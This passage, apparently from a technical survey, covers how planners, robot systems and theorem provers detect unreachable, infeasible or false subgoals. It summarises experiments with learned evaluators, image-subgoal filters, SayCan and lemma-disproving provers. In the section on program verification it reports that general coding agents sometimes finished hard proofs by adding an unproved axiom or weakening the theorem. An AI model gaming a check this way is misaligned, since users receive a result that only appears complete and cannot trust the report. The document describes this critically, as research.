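Zhao and colleagues attached the evaluator to three planners that use generated states differently.

| Planner | What it does with generated states | Effect of a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipper | Links them in a graph and heads for one of them | The state loses its links, and the others remain |
| LEAP | Arranges them in a sequence that leads to the goal | The whole sequence gets a poor score |
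| Dyna | Uses each one as the result of an imagined move | The update to the value function has no effect |

Skipper and LEAP were trained on 50 layouts and then tested on 80 new ones with four different densities of lava. In the new layouts, the agent always started far from the monster and had neither item. The world is small enough for a program to compute the true distance between any two states, so the researchers knew exactly which proposals were unreachable, which isn't possible in most benchmarks.

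The generator made few errors when it learned only from later states in the same episode. About 3% of its proposals were states that did not exist, and about 5% were states the agent could no longer reach. The evaluator needs examples from other episodes, but training the generator on them as well made it propose more states the agent could no longer reach.

Even at these rates, a planner will regularly meet unreachable subgoals. In this world, Skipper generates 64 candidate subgoals for each graph and keeps 24. If 8% of the ones it keeps are unreachable and the errors are independent, about 86% of graphs contain at least one unreachable subgoal. Skipper then compares routes through the graph, and if it overrates a link to an unreachable state, it can choose a route through that state, just as it can with a wormhole.

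The evaluator's corrections made Skipper's existing estimates of reachability much more accurate for both kinds of unreachable state. Skipper then headed for unreachable subgoals less often and succeeded more often in the new layouts.

LEAP is more fragile. It starts with 512 sequences of up to three subgoals, keeps the ones that look best, generates new sequences from them, and repeats this for ten rounds. A single unreachable subgoal ruins a sequence, and at an error rate of 8%, about 22% of random three-subgoal sequences contain at least one. Selection can increase that share, because an impossible state may make a sequence look unusually short. On 12 × 12 grids, LEAP failed so often that the results were hard to interpret, so Zhao and colleagues used 8 × 8 grids instead. On the smaller grids, the evaluator reduced the share of plans with unreachable subgoals and improved success in new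 layouts.

For Dyna, the evaluator estimates the probability that the imagined next state is really one step away. If the estimate is below 5%, the program cancels the update, which keeps false values from spreading as they did in Borderworld. Earlier research had shown that a perfect check helps in this way. The learned check helped too, bringing Dyna's value estimates closer to the true values and significantly improving its performance on the training layouts. Zhao and colleagues did not test it on new layouts, where they consider this kind of planning weaker by design.

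They also used a second grid world, RandDistShift, in which the agent starts with both items and only has to cross the lava. The agent's actions never make a state unreachable in this world, so the only unreachable proposals are states that don't exist. Skipper did well here even without the evaluator, while LEAP gained more from the evaluator than it did in SwordShieldMonster.

The best training mixture depended on the world and the planner. For Skipper, mixing same-episode targets with targets from other episodes worked best in SwordShieldMonster, where the main difficulty is states the agent can no longer reach. In RandDistShift, mixing same-episode targets with generated ones worked best. The evaluator therefore seems to help by recognizing the kind of unreachable state that is common in each world.

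LEAP's results complicate that explanation. In SwordShieldMonster, LEAP did best with generated targets, which the researchers think is because they gave it the most accurate distance estimates for *reachable* subgoals. Targets from other episodes also improved Skipper's estimates for distant reachable states. Some of the gains therefore come from better distance estimates in general, and the experiments don't show how much comes from rejecting impossible states.

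### Rejecting states that the agent can reach

The evaluator can also wrongly reject a good subgoal, which may leave the planner with riskier ones. How much this matters depends on the generator. Suppose an evaluator wrongly rejects 20% of reachable proposals and wrongly accepts 10% of unreachable ones.

| Unreachable share of proposals | Proposals needed per accepted subgoal | Unreachable share of accepted subgoals |
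|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.3 | 1% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 11% |
| 90% | 5.9 | 53% |

This evaluator removes most of the bad subgoals with little downside when the generator is good. If the generator is poor, the planner waits longer for each accepted subgoal, and more than half of the accepted subgoals are still unreachable. A generator is likely to perform worst in unfamiliar surroundings, where the evaluator's error rates probably rise too.

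Training the evaluator on impossible states can itself make it wrongly reject reachable ones. When the amount of training is fixed, more examples with impossible or distant targets mean fewer with nearby reachable ones, which matter most for choosing the next move. Half of the standard mixture therefore comes from the same episode. The effect is hard to predict, though. In SwordShieldMonster, generated targets seemed to worsen Skipper's estimates for reachable states, but they greatly improved LEAP's.

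Checking a proposal takes a single pass through a small network, so most of the downside comes from what the planner does after a rejection. Dyna can discard a whole batch of imagined moves and keep learning from real ones. Skipper and LEAP have to act, so they must either generate more subgoals or explore at random, which is dangerous near lava.

An agent that rejects every subgoal could also head straight for the final goal. In an earlier experiment in Zhao's thesis, a version of Skipper that always did this learned more slowly than the normal version but caught up later, once its policy could handle longer distances. Rejecting every subgoal may therefore hurt performance less when the agent is well trained than when it is early in training.

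### Beyond grid worlds

In a grid world, the program can detect that the agent has arrived by checking whether its current state is identical to the target state. In a video game or on a physical robot, two states are almost never identical, so the program needs a rule for which ones count as the same.

In the grid worlds, Zhao and colleagues tried a looser rule that only required the agent to come within one cell of the target. A target then covered up to five cells and counted as reachable if the agent could reach any of them. The evaluator still learned accurate estimates.

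They also adapted the evaluator to DreamerV2, a planner that learns a compressed description of each video frame and predicts future states in that form. Their rule treats two states as the same if their descriptions are close and DreamerV2 predicts similar rewards and values for both. An error in those predictions could therefore affect whether the evaluator counts a target state as reached.

In preliminary tests on Atari games with 100,000 steps of play, the evaluator barely improved performance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DreamerV2's descriptions keep changing for much of training, which leaves the evaluator little time to adapt. They expect a larger benefit in longer runs but did not have the computing power to try them.

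The team that designed the evaluator ran all of these tests. Zhao's thesis lists the small range of planners and the reliance on grid worlds as the main limitations. It also leaves open how to handle planners that try to maximize a signal rather than reach a state. These planners have no target state, so there is no distance for the evaluator to learn.

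## Subgoals drawn by image models or written by language models

The subgoal generators in the grid worlds learned from the same small world the agent acted in. A robot in a kitchen can instead use a generator already trained on images, videos or text from the internet. Such a generator contains far more information about everyday tasks than any robot's own recordings, but very little about what that robot can do in that kitchen.

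### Planning with pictures

SuSIE, a system from 2023, plans by drawing the near future:

1. A camera photographs the scene, and a person gives an instruction such as "put the red bell pepper in the bowl".
2. An image-editing model redraws the photograph to show how the scene should look about 20 time steps later.
3. A low-level policy compares the camera view with the drawing and chooses actions that bring the scene closer to it.
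4. After a fixed number of steps, the model draws a new picture from the latest photograph.

Internet videos show how objects should move, but not the motor commands that move them. The policy has to learn those commands from robot recordings, but it needs only a modest number because it covers just a few seconds at a time. UniPi, another system from 2023, generates a short video instead of a single image, and a second network infers the action between consecutive frames.

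Large robot models still use this idea. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) give their robot model a written step and a generated picture of the result. They point out that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle, which a picture can show.

Generated pictures fail in three main ways. Some are physically impossible. The survey *From Video to Control* (2026) lists objects that slide before anything touches them, pass through each other or lose parts. Image models are trained to produce likely-looking pictures, and nothing in that training enforces the laws of physics.

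Other pictures show scenes that are possible but make no progress on the instruction. In one trial with the pepper, SuSIE drew a scene that did not lead towards the bowl, and the robot hesitated and dropped the pepper. SuSIE draws each new picture from wherever the robot has ended up, so one off-task picture tends to lead to more.

A generated image can also show the right scene with visual artefacts, such as wrong colours, blur or a distorted object. The policy learned from pairs of real images, so these artefacts can cause it to make mistakes.

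### Filtering the pictures and tolerating their flaws

Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024), in *GHIL-Glue*, added a remedy for off-task pictures and another for artefacts to both SuSIE and UniPi.

The remedy for off-task pictures is a filter. The generator produces four to eight candidates, and the robot uses the one that a classifier rates highest. The classifier estimates the probability that going from the camera image to the candidate makes progress on the instruction. Half of its training examples are correct. Each of these contains a frame from a successful recording, a frame from 16 to 24 steps later and the matching instruction. The other half are wrong in one of these ways:

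- 40% have an instruction from elsewhere in the data.
- 40% have the two frames in reverse order, so that the task runs backwards.
- 20% have a later frame from elsewhere in the data.

The classifier's training images all come from recordings, so it never trains on an impossible image. Zhao and colleagues filled a similar gap by adding the generator's own proposals to their evaluator's training data. The classifier also has no information about the low-level policy, so it cannot filter subgoals by whether the policy can reach them, which Hatch and colleagues leave to future work.

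To deal with artefacts, Hatch and colleagues alter the current image and the goal image separately when they train the policy and the classifier. Researchers routinely crop training images at random and shift their brightness, contrast and colours so that a policy can cope with new conditions, but they usually make the same changes to both images. The two then match in a way that a camera image and a generated picture often do not.

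They tested this on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm at a desk has to complete five instructions in a row. The colours, object shapes and furniture positions in the test differ from those in training. The table shows how many instructions the arm completed on average.

| Version | SuSIE | UniPi |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 2.94 | 1.02 |
| Filter only | 2.96 | 1.36 |
| Separate image changes only | 3.51 | 1.10 |
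| Both | 3.69 | 1.56 |

The filter alone did almost nothing for SuSIE. When only the classifier was trained with separate image changes, the result was still just 2.93, because the policy could not reliably follow even a well-chosen image. Training only the policy this way gave 3.56, barely better than using no filter. The filter therefore helped only when both networks could tolerate artefacts. Choosing a better video helped UniPi more, because its second network compares two frames from the same generated video, which are less mismatched.

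Choosing among 4, 8 or 16 candidates gave nearly the same result (3.63, 3.69 and 3.63). Larger pools didn't cause the decline that Kwok and colleagues found with an older robot scorer.

Hatch and colleagues used a physical arm to run 30 trials of each of four tasks with unfamiliar objects. SuSIE succeeded in 65 of the 120 trials, GHIL-Glue in 84, and OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, in 74. Nearly half of GHIL-Glue's gain over SuSIE came from one task, putting sushi on a towel, where successes rose from 19 to 28. Hatch and colleagues tested the two remedies separately only in simulation.

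The classifier also made mistakes. When the instruction was to put a banana into a drawer, it gave its highest rating to a picture of the banana going into a bowl. Hatch and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training data contain many recordings of objects going into bowls. The robot followed the picture, but it recovered when the next set of pictures all showed the drawer.

### Realistic pictures and useful ones

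A more powerful image model does not necessarily draw better subgoals. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao et al., 2026) compared nine image generators on CALVIN using two fixed policies, one of them GHIL-Glue's. The robot's success correlated strongly with whether the image showed the right object moved (rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.95 for the two policies) and whether it showed that object in the right place (0.90 and 0.88), but only weakly with photorealism (0.25 and 0.07).

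Chatterjee and colleagues' generator first marks where the object is and where it should end up, then draws the scene using those marks. With one of the policies, it achieved 73.1% success on single tasks, compared with 63.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. On chains of five tasks, the figures were 30.9% and 4.4%. They attribute this difference to unwanted changes that accumulated along the chain, since each generated picture was the starting image for the next. But in another simulator, designed to predict results on a physical robot, Gemini 3 Pro Image came first, with 12 successes in 96 trials against 10.

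A weak policy limits the value of even a perfect goal image. Given true images of the finished task, the first policy succeeded on 73.6% of single tasks, while GHIL-Glue's policy succeeded on only 39.0%.

### Correcting a video with a transition model

A transition model can test whether any actions lead from one frame to the next, which GHIL-Glue's classifier can't do. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (Ziakas, Bar and Russo, 2026) uses a learned transition model to correct generated videos. Its main test is Push-T, a simulation in which a disc must push a T-shaped block into a target position. A video model receives images of the start and the goal and fills in the frames between them. If it hasn't been trained on Push-T, it often generates impossible events, such as the block changing shape, or the disc passing through the block or jumping straight to the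 goal.

The planner treats the video as a draft. It converts the frames into compressed states, and then adjusts the states and the actions together to minimize

a × (distance from the video) + b × (final distance from the goal) + c × (size of the actions)

where a, b and c are fixed weights. Each state must also match what the transition model predicts from the states and actions before it. The penalty for breaking this rule starts low, which keeps the plan close to the video, and rises in each round of adjustment. If a frame shows the disc inside the block, the plan gradually moves away from that frame.

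The table gives the percentage of 50 tasks solved, each of which took an expert 25 steps.

| How the planner uses the video | Video model with no extra training | Video model trained on 100 demonstrations | Recording of an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| As fixed waypoints | 8 | 12 | 60 |
| As a draft to correct | 56 | 82 | 98 |

Infeasible frames probably explain much of the collapse with fixed waypoints, but not all of it. Ziakas and colleagues take the collapse as proof that the generated frames are not feasible, but fixing the waypoints also lowered performance by 38 percentage points with an expert's recording (last column), in which every frame is reachable. With videos from the trained model, the drop was 70 points.

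Correction did not fully make up for the errors in the worst videos, which gave a lower success rate than planning without any video. That gap is only six tasks out of 50, so it could be due to chance. On longer tasks of 80 steps, planning with the trained video model succeeded only 6% of the time, the same as a planner that sampled action sequences without a video. At 25 steps, that planner solved 74% of the tasks but took 277 seconds per task, compared with 86 seconds for the video method.

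The correction depends on the accuracy of the transition model. If the model wrongly predicts that the disc can pass through the block, a corrected plan may still send the disc through it, which is another case of model exploitation. *From Video to Control* describes systematic checking of physical consistency as an open problem.

*PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) uses generated pictures more loosely, on a physical robot arm. A video model generates six subgoal images. Starting from a learned policy's suggestions, a planner then searches for actions that a transition model predicts will bring the scene closer to the current subgoal. The arm completed 55 of 80 pick-and-place trials with this method, 44 when the search started without the policy's suggestions, and 11 when the policy acted alone.

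When the planner had only a photograph of the finished task as its goal, it completed no tasks. It looked only two steps ahead, and reaching for a cup at first makes the scene look less like the photograph. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some generated subgoals may be unreachable or badly timed. Their robot moves on to the next subgoal after two actions. This limits the time it can spend on an impossible subgoal, but the robot also moves on when it has fallen behind and needs more time.

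### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

Written subgoals have no visual artefacts, but a text-only language model cannot detect whether there is a sponge on the counter. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a system called SayCan. The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description. For every skill, a language model gives the probability that it is the right next step, and a value function estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to succeed at it now. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product of the two numbers, adds it to the written plan, and repeats until the best next step is "done".

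Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view.

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The robot correctly goes to find a sponge. Now suppose the value function mistakes a yellow packet on the counter for a sponge and estimates the chance of picking it up at 0.70. The product rises to 0.42, and the robot tries to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Any estimate above 0.45 would have the same effect.

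The multiplication provides some protection because an estimated probability cannot exceed 1. In this example, the planner can never choose a skill with a usefulness below 0.27, however inflated the skill's estimated chance of success. The dangerous errors are therefore the ones made on steps that already sound sensible.

A failed step can also mislead the language model. SayCan adds each chosen skill to the plan without checking that it worked, so the next suggestions may depend on the robot holding a sponge that it failed to pick up. Only the value functions can then guard against these suggestions, and one of them has already overestimated the failed skill's chance of success.

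Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84% of its plans correct, compared with 67% when the robot ignored the value functions. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that depended on the current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. On these, the value functions raised the share of correct plans from 18% to 64%, and most of the remaining failures came from wrong estimates of success. Across all instructions, such estimates caused 35% of errors, and the language model caused the rest.

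### Separating the proposer from the critic

SayCan's value functions evaluate only the next step, but a plan can also fail because a later step needs something that no earlier step provides. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) checks for such gaps in Crafter, a two-dimensional game that resembles Minecraft. Crafter's 22 achievements range from collecting wood to mining a diamond. A learned policy plays the game, and language models regularly give it a plan of three subgoals.

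Before play starts, a large language model reads the research paper that describes the game and part of the game's code, and produces a graph of subgoals. For each subgoal, the graph lists what the player needs first and what changes when the player achieves it. Making a wooden sword, for example, requires both wood and a table. During play, a smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, fills three separate roles:

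1. The proposer writes three plans.
2. The critic compares the requirements of each subgoal with the player's inventory and surroundings. It then ranks the plans and decides whether the best one needs changes.
3. If it does, the refiner writes a final plan, using all three proposals and the critic's comments.

The table shows how removing parts of the system changes its score, which is a kind of average success rate over the 22 achievements, measured over a million game steps of training.

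| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 17.6 |
| Refiner rewrites every plan | 16.7 |
| Single model writes the plan | 15.4 |
| No refiner | 15.3 |
| No subgoal graph | 14.8 |
| Random choice among the three proposals | 14.0 |
| No critic | 13.9 |
| No information about the game | 13.1 |

The standard deviations are between 1.1 and 1.8 points, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, a proposer and a refiner without a critic did worse than a single model. In that setup, the refiner rewrites plans without feedback on what is wrong with them. A similar learning method with no language model scored 14.9, so plans that no critic had checked may not have helped at all.

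Transcripts of the planning show the critic catching some errors and making others. In one case, it rejected the subgoal of collecting stone because the player had no wooden pickaxe. In another, it wrote in a single sentence that the player had no sword and that there was a sword in the inventory. It also noted that one plan required a table the player had not yet placed, but ranked that plan first and marked it as needing no changes.

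The refiner can spoil a good plan. In a test where it rewrote every plan, the best proposal was to place a table, collect stone and make a stone pickaxe, and the critic had approved all three steps. The refiner dropped the table and added a furnace, even though making the pickaxe requires a table.

These mistakes do less damage than they would in SayCan because the policy chooses its own actions and receives only a small bonus for completing subgoals. In one example, the policy built a table on its way to making stone tools.

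An ordinary program could probably avoid the critic's contradictions by comparing the requirements listed in the graph with the inventory reported by the game. Fan and colleagues already use simple rules to detect when the player has achieved a subgoal. This approach would be harder to use in a kitchen, because nobody has a complete list of its rules. Fan and colleagues call their reliance on detailed advance information about the environment a notable limitation.

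### What each check can detect

| Check | What it examines | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHIL-Glue's classifier | Camera image, generated picture and instruction | A picture of the wrong task | A picture the policy cannot match |
| Transition model of Ziakas and colleagues | Changes from one state to the next | A block that jumps or changes shape | An impossible move that the model predicts |
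| SayCan's value functions | Camera image and one skill | A missing object | A requirement of a later step |
| Critic of Fan and colleagues | Written description of the scene and listed requirements | A missing tool | Anything the description leaves out |

Suppose a one-armed robot is holding a plate and has to put it in a closed cupboard. "Put the plate in the cupboard" is a sensible next step, but the door has to be open first. A critic can catch this if its list of preconditions includes an open door and the scene description records that the door is closed.

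An image model might instead draw the plate on the shelf with the door open. The right object is in the right place, so a classifier that checks for progress could well accept the image. But the robot would have to put the plate down, open the door and pick the plate up again, which it can't do in 20 steps. A transition model could reveal the problem if it had learned how doors and grippers behave. A locked door may look exactly like an unlocked one in the camera image, and then none of these checks would catch the problem unless some other source of information indicated that it was locked.

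Using both words and pictures does not automatically provide a second check. In π0.7, the image model draws its picture from the same written step that the policy receives. If that step does not mention the door, the picture may show the plate already on the shelf.

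## False lemmas in automated theorem proving

Theorem provers have a much more reliable check than a robot, which can't confirm that a cupboard is unlocked until it pulls the door. They write statements and proofs in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called a *proof checker* accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results that already have proofs. A learned scorer of informal reasoning, by contrast, can give a wrong step a high score.

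A prover often splits a hard theorem into subgoals called *lemmas*, smaller statements that together imply the theorem. It has to prove this implication and each lemma. It can prove the implication first because Lean provisionally accepts the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof.

The theorem that 3 divides n³ − n for every whole number n would follow immediately from the lemma "3 divides n² − 1", since n³ − n = n(n² − 1). The lemma holds for n = 1 and n = 2 but fails at n = 3, where n² − 1 is 8. Adding the condition that 3 does not divide n makes the lemma true. Every such n has the form 3k + 1 or 3k − 1, so n² − 1 is 9k² + 6k or 9k² − 6k, and 3 divides both. If 3 does divide n, it also divides n(n² − 1), so that case needs no lemma.

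A false lemma can never be part of a finished proof, because it has no valid proof, but it can still use up the search budget. A failed attempt doesn't show whether a lemma is false or just difficult, so the prover may keep trying to prove a false one.

### Why false lemmas look useful

Nagashima and Goc (2026), in *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL*, say that a good lemma must help to prove the theorem, be provable, and be easier to prove than the theorem.

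The first two conditions tend to conflict. A contradiction such as 0 = 1 implies every statement, including the theorem, but it has no proof. The statement 1 = 1 is trivial to prove but doesn't help prove anything else. The more a lemma implies, the more ways it can be false. A prover that favors lemmas from which the theorem follows easily will therefore tend to pick false ones, just as a Sokoban solver can choose a board that looks nearly solved because a box is missing.

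In *MechMath*, Qiu, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a case from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Their system had to show that y(π − y)/π is at most sin y for y between 0 and π/2. By a standard result, sin y is at least 2y/π on this range, so the language model tried to show that y(π − y)/π is at most 2y/π, which would have completed the argument. But this inequality is false for all y above 0 and below about 1.14, which is most of the range. At y = 0.5, for example, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.32.

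MechMath uses a language model to look for such errors. The model flagged 1.2% of lemmas as logically flawed on the Putnam problems, 1.5% on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and 7.1% on 40 number theory problems from the ProverBench benchmark. Four of those 40 problems were misstated, which may explain part of the higher rate.

Even a low rate of false lemmas matters in a long proof. If errors are independent, a plan with 20 lemmas has a 21% chance of containing at least one false lemma at a rate of 1.2%, and a 77% chance at 7.1%. The true rates could be higher, since the language model may have missed some false lemmas.

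### Disproof and revision in Goedel-Architect

Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Architect*, introduced a prover that tries to disprove its own lemmas. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes a plan as a graph of definitions and lemmas that lead to the theorem. Each lemma lists the other entries its proof may use, and a program checks that no lemma depends on itself, even indirectly.
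2. Provers work on all the lemmas in parallel. Each prover is a language model that can test proofs in Lean and search its library. It receives only its own lemma and the entries that the lemma lists.
3. For each lemma, the prover returns a proof, a formal disproof or a written diagnosis.
4. A language model revises the graph, and the provers try again.

A formal disproof is a Lean proof of the lemma's negation. For the lemma about n² − 1, it is enough to prove that 3 does not divide 3² − 1.

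| Result for a lemma | What the prover returns | Typical revision |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | A Lean proof | Keep the lemma and its proof |
| Disproved | A Lean proof of the negation | Add a missing condition, correct the statement or drop it |
| Suspected false | An argument without a formal disproof | The same |
| Too hard | A proposal for smaller lemmas | Split the lemma |

Each attempt to prove a lemma can use up to 65,536 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes), with up to four retries. Trying to prove an undetected false lemma can therefore use more than 250,000 tokens in a single round.

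Chung and colleagues tested the system on PutnamBench, a set of 672 Putnam problems written in Lean. The system solved 200 problems (29.8%) with its first graph, and up to 16 rounds of revision raised the total to 508 (75.6%). The run cost $294, nearly two-thirds of which was spent on the 164 unsolved problems. These cost $1.14 each on average, compared with $0.21 for solved problems.

The provers formally disproved lemmas in 292 of the 672 problems, between one and four in each. Every lemma had a proof in the 200 problems solved without revision, so the disproofs all came from the other 472 problems, about 62% of which had at least one.

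One false lemma came from a plan for proving that c is a non-negative whole number if nᶜ is a whole number for every positive whole number n. According to the lemma, every non-decreasing function with whole-number values that satisfies f(ab) = f(a)f(b) is a power, nᵏ. The prover disproved this with the function that is always zero. The revision added the condition f(1) = 1, the same kind of repair as in the example about n³ − n.

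Another disproof exposed an error in translating an idea into Lean. Doubling a number adds a zero to the end of its binary digits, so 101 (five) becomes 1010 (ten). Lean's library lists the digits in reverse order, so the zero belongs at the start of the list, but the formal lemma put it at the end. The revision corrected this lemma and a similar one about multiplying by four, and replaced the lemmas that relied on the wrong order.

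### How much disproof adds

The rise from 29.8% to 75.6% measures the effect of revision as a whole, which also splits hard lemmas and changes the links between them. Chung and colleagues did not test a version without disproof, so their results don't show how many of the 308 extra problems depended on it.

Zhou and Tripakis (2025), in *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation*, tested refutation separately and found no benefit. They worked with TLA+, a language for specifying systems such as networks of cooperating computers. In their method, a language model splits a claim into sub-claims, automatic provers check that these imply the claim, and the program then repeats the process on each sub-claim. They added a step that tried to prove the negation of every sub-claim and rejected the split if it succeeded. On their 119 theorems, this step caught no false sub-claims that the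 other checks had missed.

They suggest that language models may rarely propose plainly false sub-claims, or that checking whether the sub-claims imply the parent claim may already reject bad splits. The second explanation probably doesn't hold in general, because a false lemma can easily pass that check, as the one about n² − 1 does.

The refutation step may also have missed some false sub-claims. It presumably used the same automatic provers as the rest of the system, which stop after at most 45 seconds per statement. Goedel-Architect's provers, by contrast, are language models, which can work out a counterexample and then write the Lean proof. The TLA+ test also left little room to show improvement. With its best language model, the system proved 68 theorems, while a version that used only automatic provers, without splitting, had already proved 56.

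### Counterexample finders and smaller repairs

A prover can often detect a false lemma by testing examples, without using a language model. The lemma about n² − 1 fails for a third of all whole numbers, so ten random tests would catch it 98% of the time. But if a lemma fails for only one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have a 0.1% chance of catching it. A claim that something exists is even harder to refute, because no single example can disprove it.

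Nagashima and Goc's Abduction Prover uses this approach in Isabelle, another system for writing and checking proofs. It generates candidate lemmas from templates and from small changes to the goal, without machine learning. One kind of change deletes a function. This can turn a true statement about reversing a list into the claim that reversing leaves the order unchanged, which is false for any list of two different items.

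The program first runs Quickcheck, a tool that evaluates a statement on test values. If Quickcheck finds no counterexample, the program runs Nitpick, which searches more thoroughly but often takes more computation. The program saves the results so that it never tests the same candidate twice.

To find out which of the remaining candidates are useful, the program temporarily assumes all of them, lets an automatic prover try to prove the goal, and checks which candidates the proof used. A false candidate that the counterexample finders missed could make the goal provable by contradiction, and the program might then overlook a useful true one. Nagashima and Goc give one worked example of their design but no success rates or running times, so it is unknown how much work the counterexample finders save.

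*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) gives cost figures for CoCo-Prover, a system that proves computer programs correct. CoCo-Prover screens each proposed lemma with random tests and a language model. When a proof attempt fails, it looks for concrete values that make the unproved goal false. If it finds some, it returns to the nearest point in the proof that doesn't depend on the mistake and discards only the work that does. To make this possible, it treats a lemma as provisional until it has proved everything the lemma relies on.

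With the language model GPT-5.6 Terra, CoCo-Prover solved all 161 problems in the CLEVER benchmark for $100 and all 189 in the VERINA benchmark for $245. Its strongest competitor, Humanize, solved 157 of the CLEVER problems. On those 157, CoCo-Prover cost $94 and Humanize cost $137. On a third benchmark, AlgoVeri, their costs differed by only 1%.

Yao and colleagues also removed parts of the system and ran it on 30 problems with a different model.

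| Version of CoCo-Prover | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 30 | $111 |
| No rule-based automatic proving | 29 | $117 |
| Fixed order of actions | 29 | $155 |
| No proposed lemmas | 27 | $157 |

Proposing lemmas was therefore worth the risk that some would be false, at least in this small test. Yao and colleagues did not test the system without the counterexample search or the backtracking, so how much each one helped is unknown here too.

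MechMath provides some evidence that small repairs to a proof save money. When a proof fails, MechMath replaces only the faulty part with a placeholder and treats that part as a new lemma. Qiu and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods on four Putnam problems, allowing 128 language model calls per problem. Starting again after every failure solved none, and repeatedly correcting the whole proof solved three. MechMath solved all four, and on one of them it cost $20, compared with $56 for repeated correction.

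Yao and colleagues also found that general coding agents sometimes finished a hard proof by adding an axiom (an assumption accepted without proof) or by weakening the theorem. A false lemma could enter a proof as such an axiom. The final check therefore has to reject invalid steps, added axioms, leftover placeholders and any change to the theorem.

### True lemmas that do not help

A counterexample search can't rule out a lemma that is true but doesn't bring the prover closer to the theorem. One of the splits that Zhou and Tripakis examined included the goal's contrapositive, which says "if not B, then not A" instead of "if A, then B". The two statements are equivalent, so the split made no progress. The automatic provers also failed to confirm within their time limit that one implied the other.

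Other useless lemmas are harmless. In a proof about a two-digit number whose cube is 912,673, the system stated 97³ = 912,673 and 9 + 7 = 16 as separate lemmas. Both are trivial to prove and unnecessary for the proof.

A lemma that restates the goal wastes more work, because the prover may split it into another restatement, and so on. If MechMath gets a lemma identical to the one it is trying to prove, it treats this as no progress and tries a direct proof again. It stops after a set number of these retries. This rule could miss a reworded version of the same lemma.

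A useful lemma can also be harder to prove than the theorem, and its logical strength is a poor guide to its difficulty. Nagashima and Goc's example involves two programs that reverse a list, such as a pile of cards. The first program moves the cards one at a time from the top of the pile to the top of a second pile. The second program reverses all the cards except the top one, then puts that card at the bottom. The theorem is that both programs give the same result if the second pile starts empty.

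The natural proof assumes the theorem for smaller piles and then adds a card. It gets stuck because the second pile is no longer empty after the first move, so the assumption doesn't apply. The solution is to prove a more general lemma, that the first program always puts the reversed cards on top of whatever was already in the second pile. This lemma is stronger than the theorem but easier to prove, because the assumption about smaller piles now also covers a second pile that isn't empty.

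Greater generality can also make a lemma harder. If k must be a whole number, the repaired lemma about powers includes the original competition problem as a special case, along with many other functions. The general version is easier in the card example, but a counterexample search can't show whether it is easier here. According to Nagashima and Goc, the only way to confirm that a lemma is easier is to prove it with less computation.

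Goedel-Architect usually splits a lemma that seems true but too hard to prove. One problem needed a proof that a polynomial of degree five with five different whole-number roots must have more than two non-zero coefficients. The prover ran out of budget, but its diagnosis divided the argument into cases. The next revision made these cases separate lemmas, and the provers proved them all and solved the problem.

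Revision can't always make up for a poor first plan. Goedel-Architect failed to solve nine difficult problems in 4 to 12 runs each. It solved all nine when Chung and colleagues based the first graph on an ordinary-language proof by another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The earlier runs may never have produced the lemmas they needed, much as a subgoal search can miss a necessary detour. Gemini's mathematical ability may also explain part of the improvement.

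### Provers without a prescribed plan

By late 2026, the strongest provers had solved almost all of PutnamBench. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple program that lets one language model edit a Lean file, shows it the checker's response after every edit, and continues until a proof passes or the money runs out. The model can introduce lemmas, but the program doesn't require a plan. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems with one run per problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO and proved eight statements that a public collection listed as open.

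These results raise doubts about whether explicit lemma graphs are necessary. Using the same language model as Goedel-Architect, h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems at an estimated $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect solved at most 597, at $1.47 per problem, with up to four attempts at each and ordinary-language proofs to guide them. Chung and colleagues compared their system, which uses lemma graphs, with a single agent that had access to Lean. Their system solved 76.0% of 200 problems, and the agent solved 54.5%. Since h1 solved 89.0% of the full benchmark without a graph, much of that gap probably came from the design of that agent.

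After each rejected proof, h1 summarizes its verified progress and the lessons from its failures, then continues from the same file. This raised its total from 554 to 598, so learning from failed attempts helped even without a lemma graph. Explicit graphs may still help in larger projects. Moalla and colleagues note that h1 works on a single file, whereas formalizing a proof as long as that of Fermat's Last Theorem requires tracking dependencies across many files.

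Disproof was clearly useful for finding errors in the theorems themselves. For example, h1 disproved a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved in the 2000s. The short disproof revealed that whoever translated the conjecture into Lean had left out a condition.
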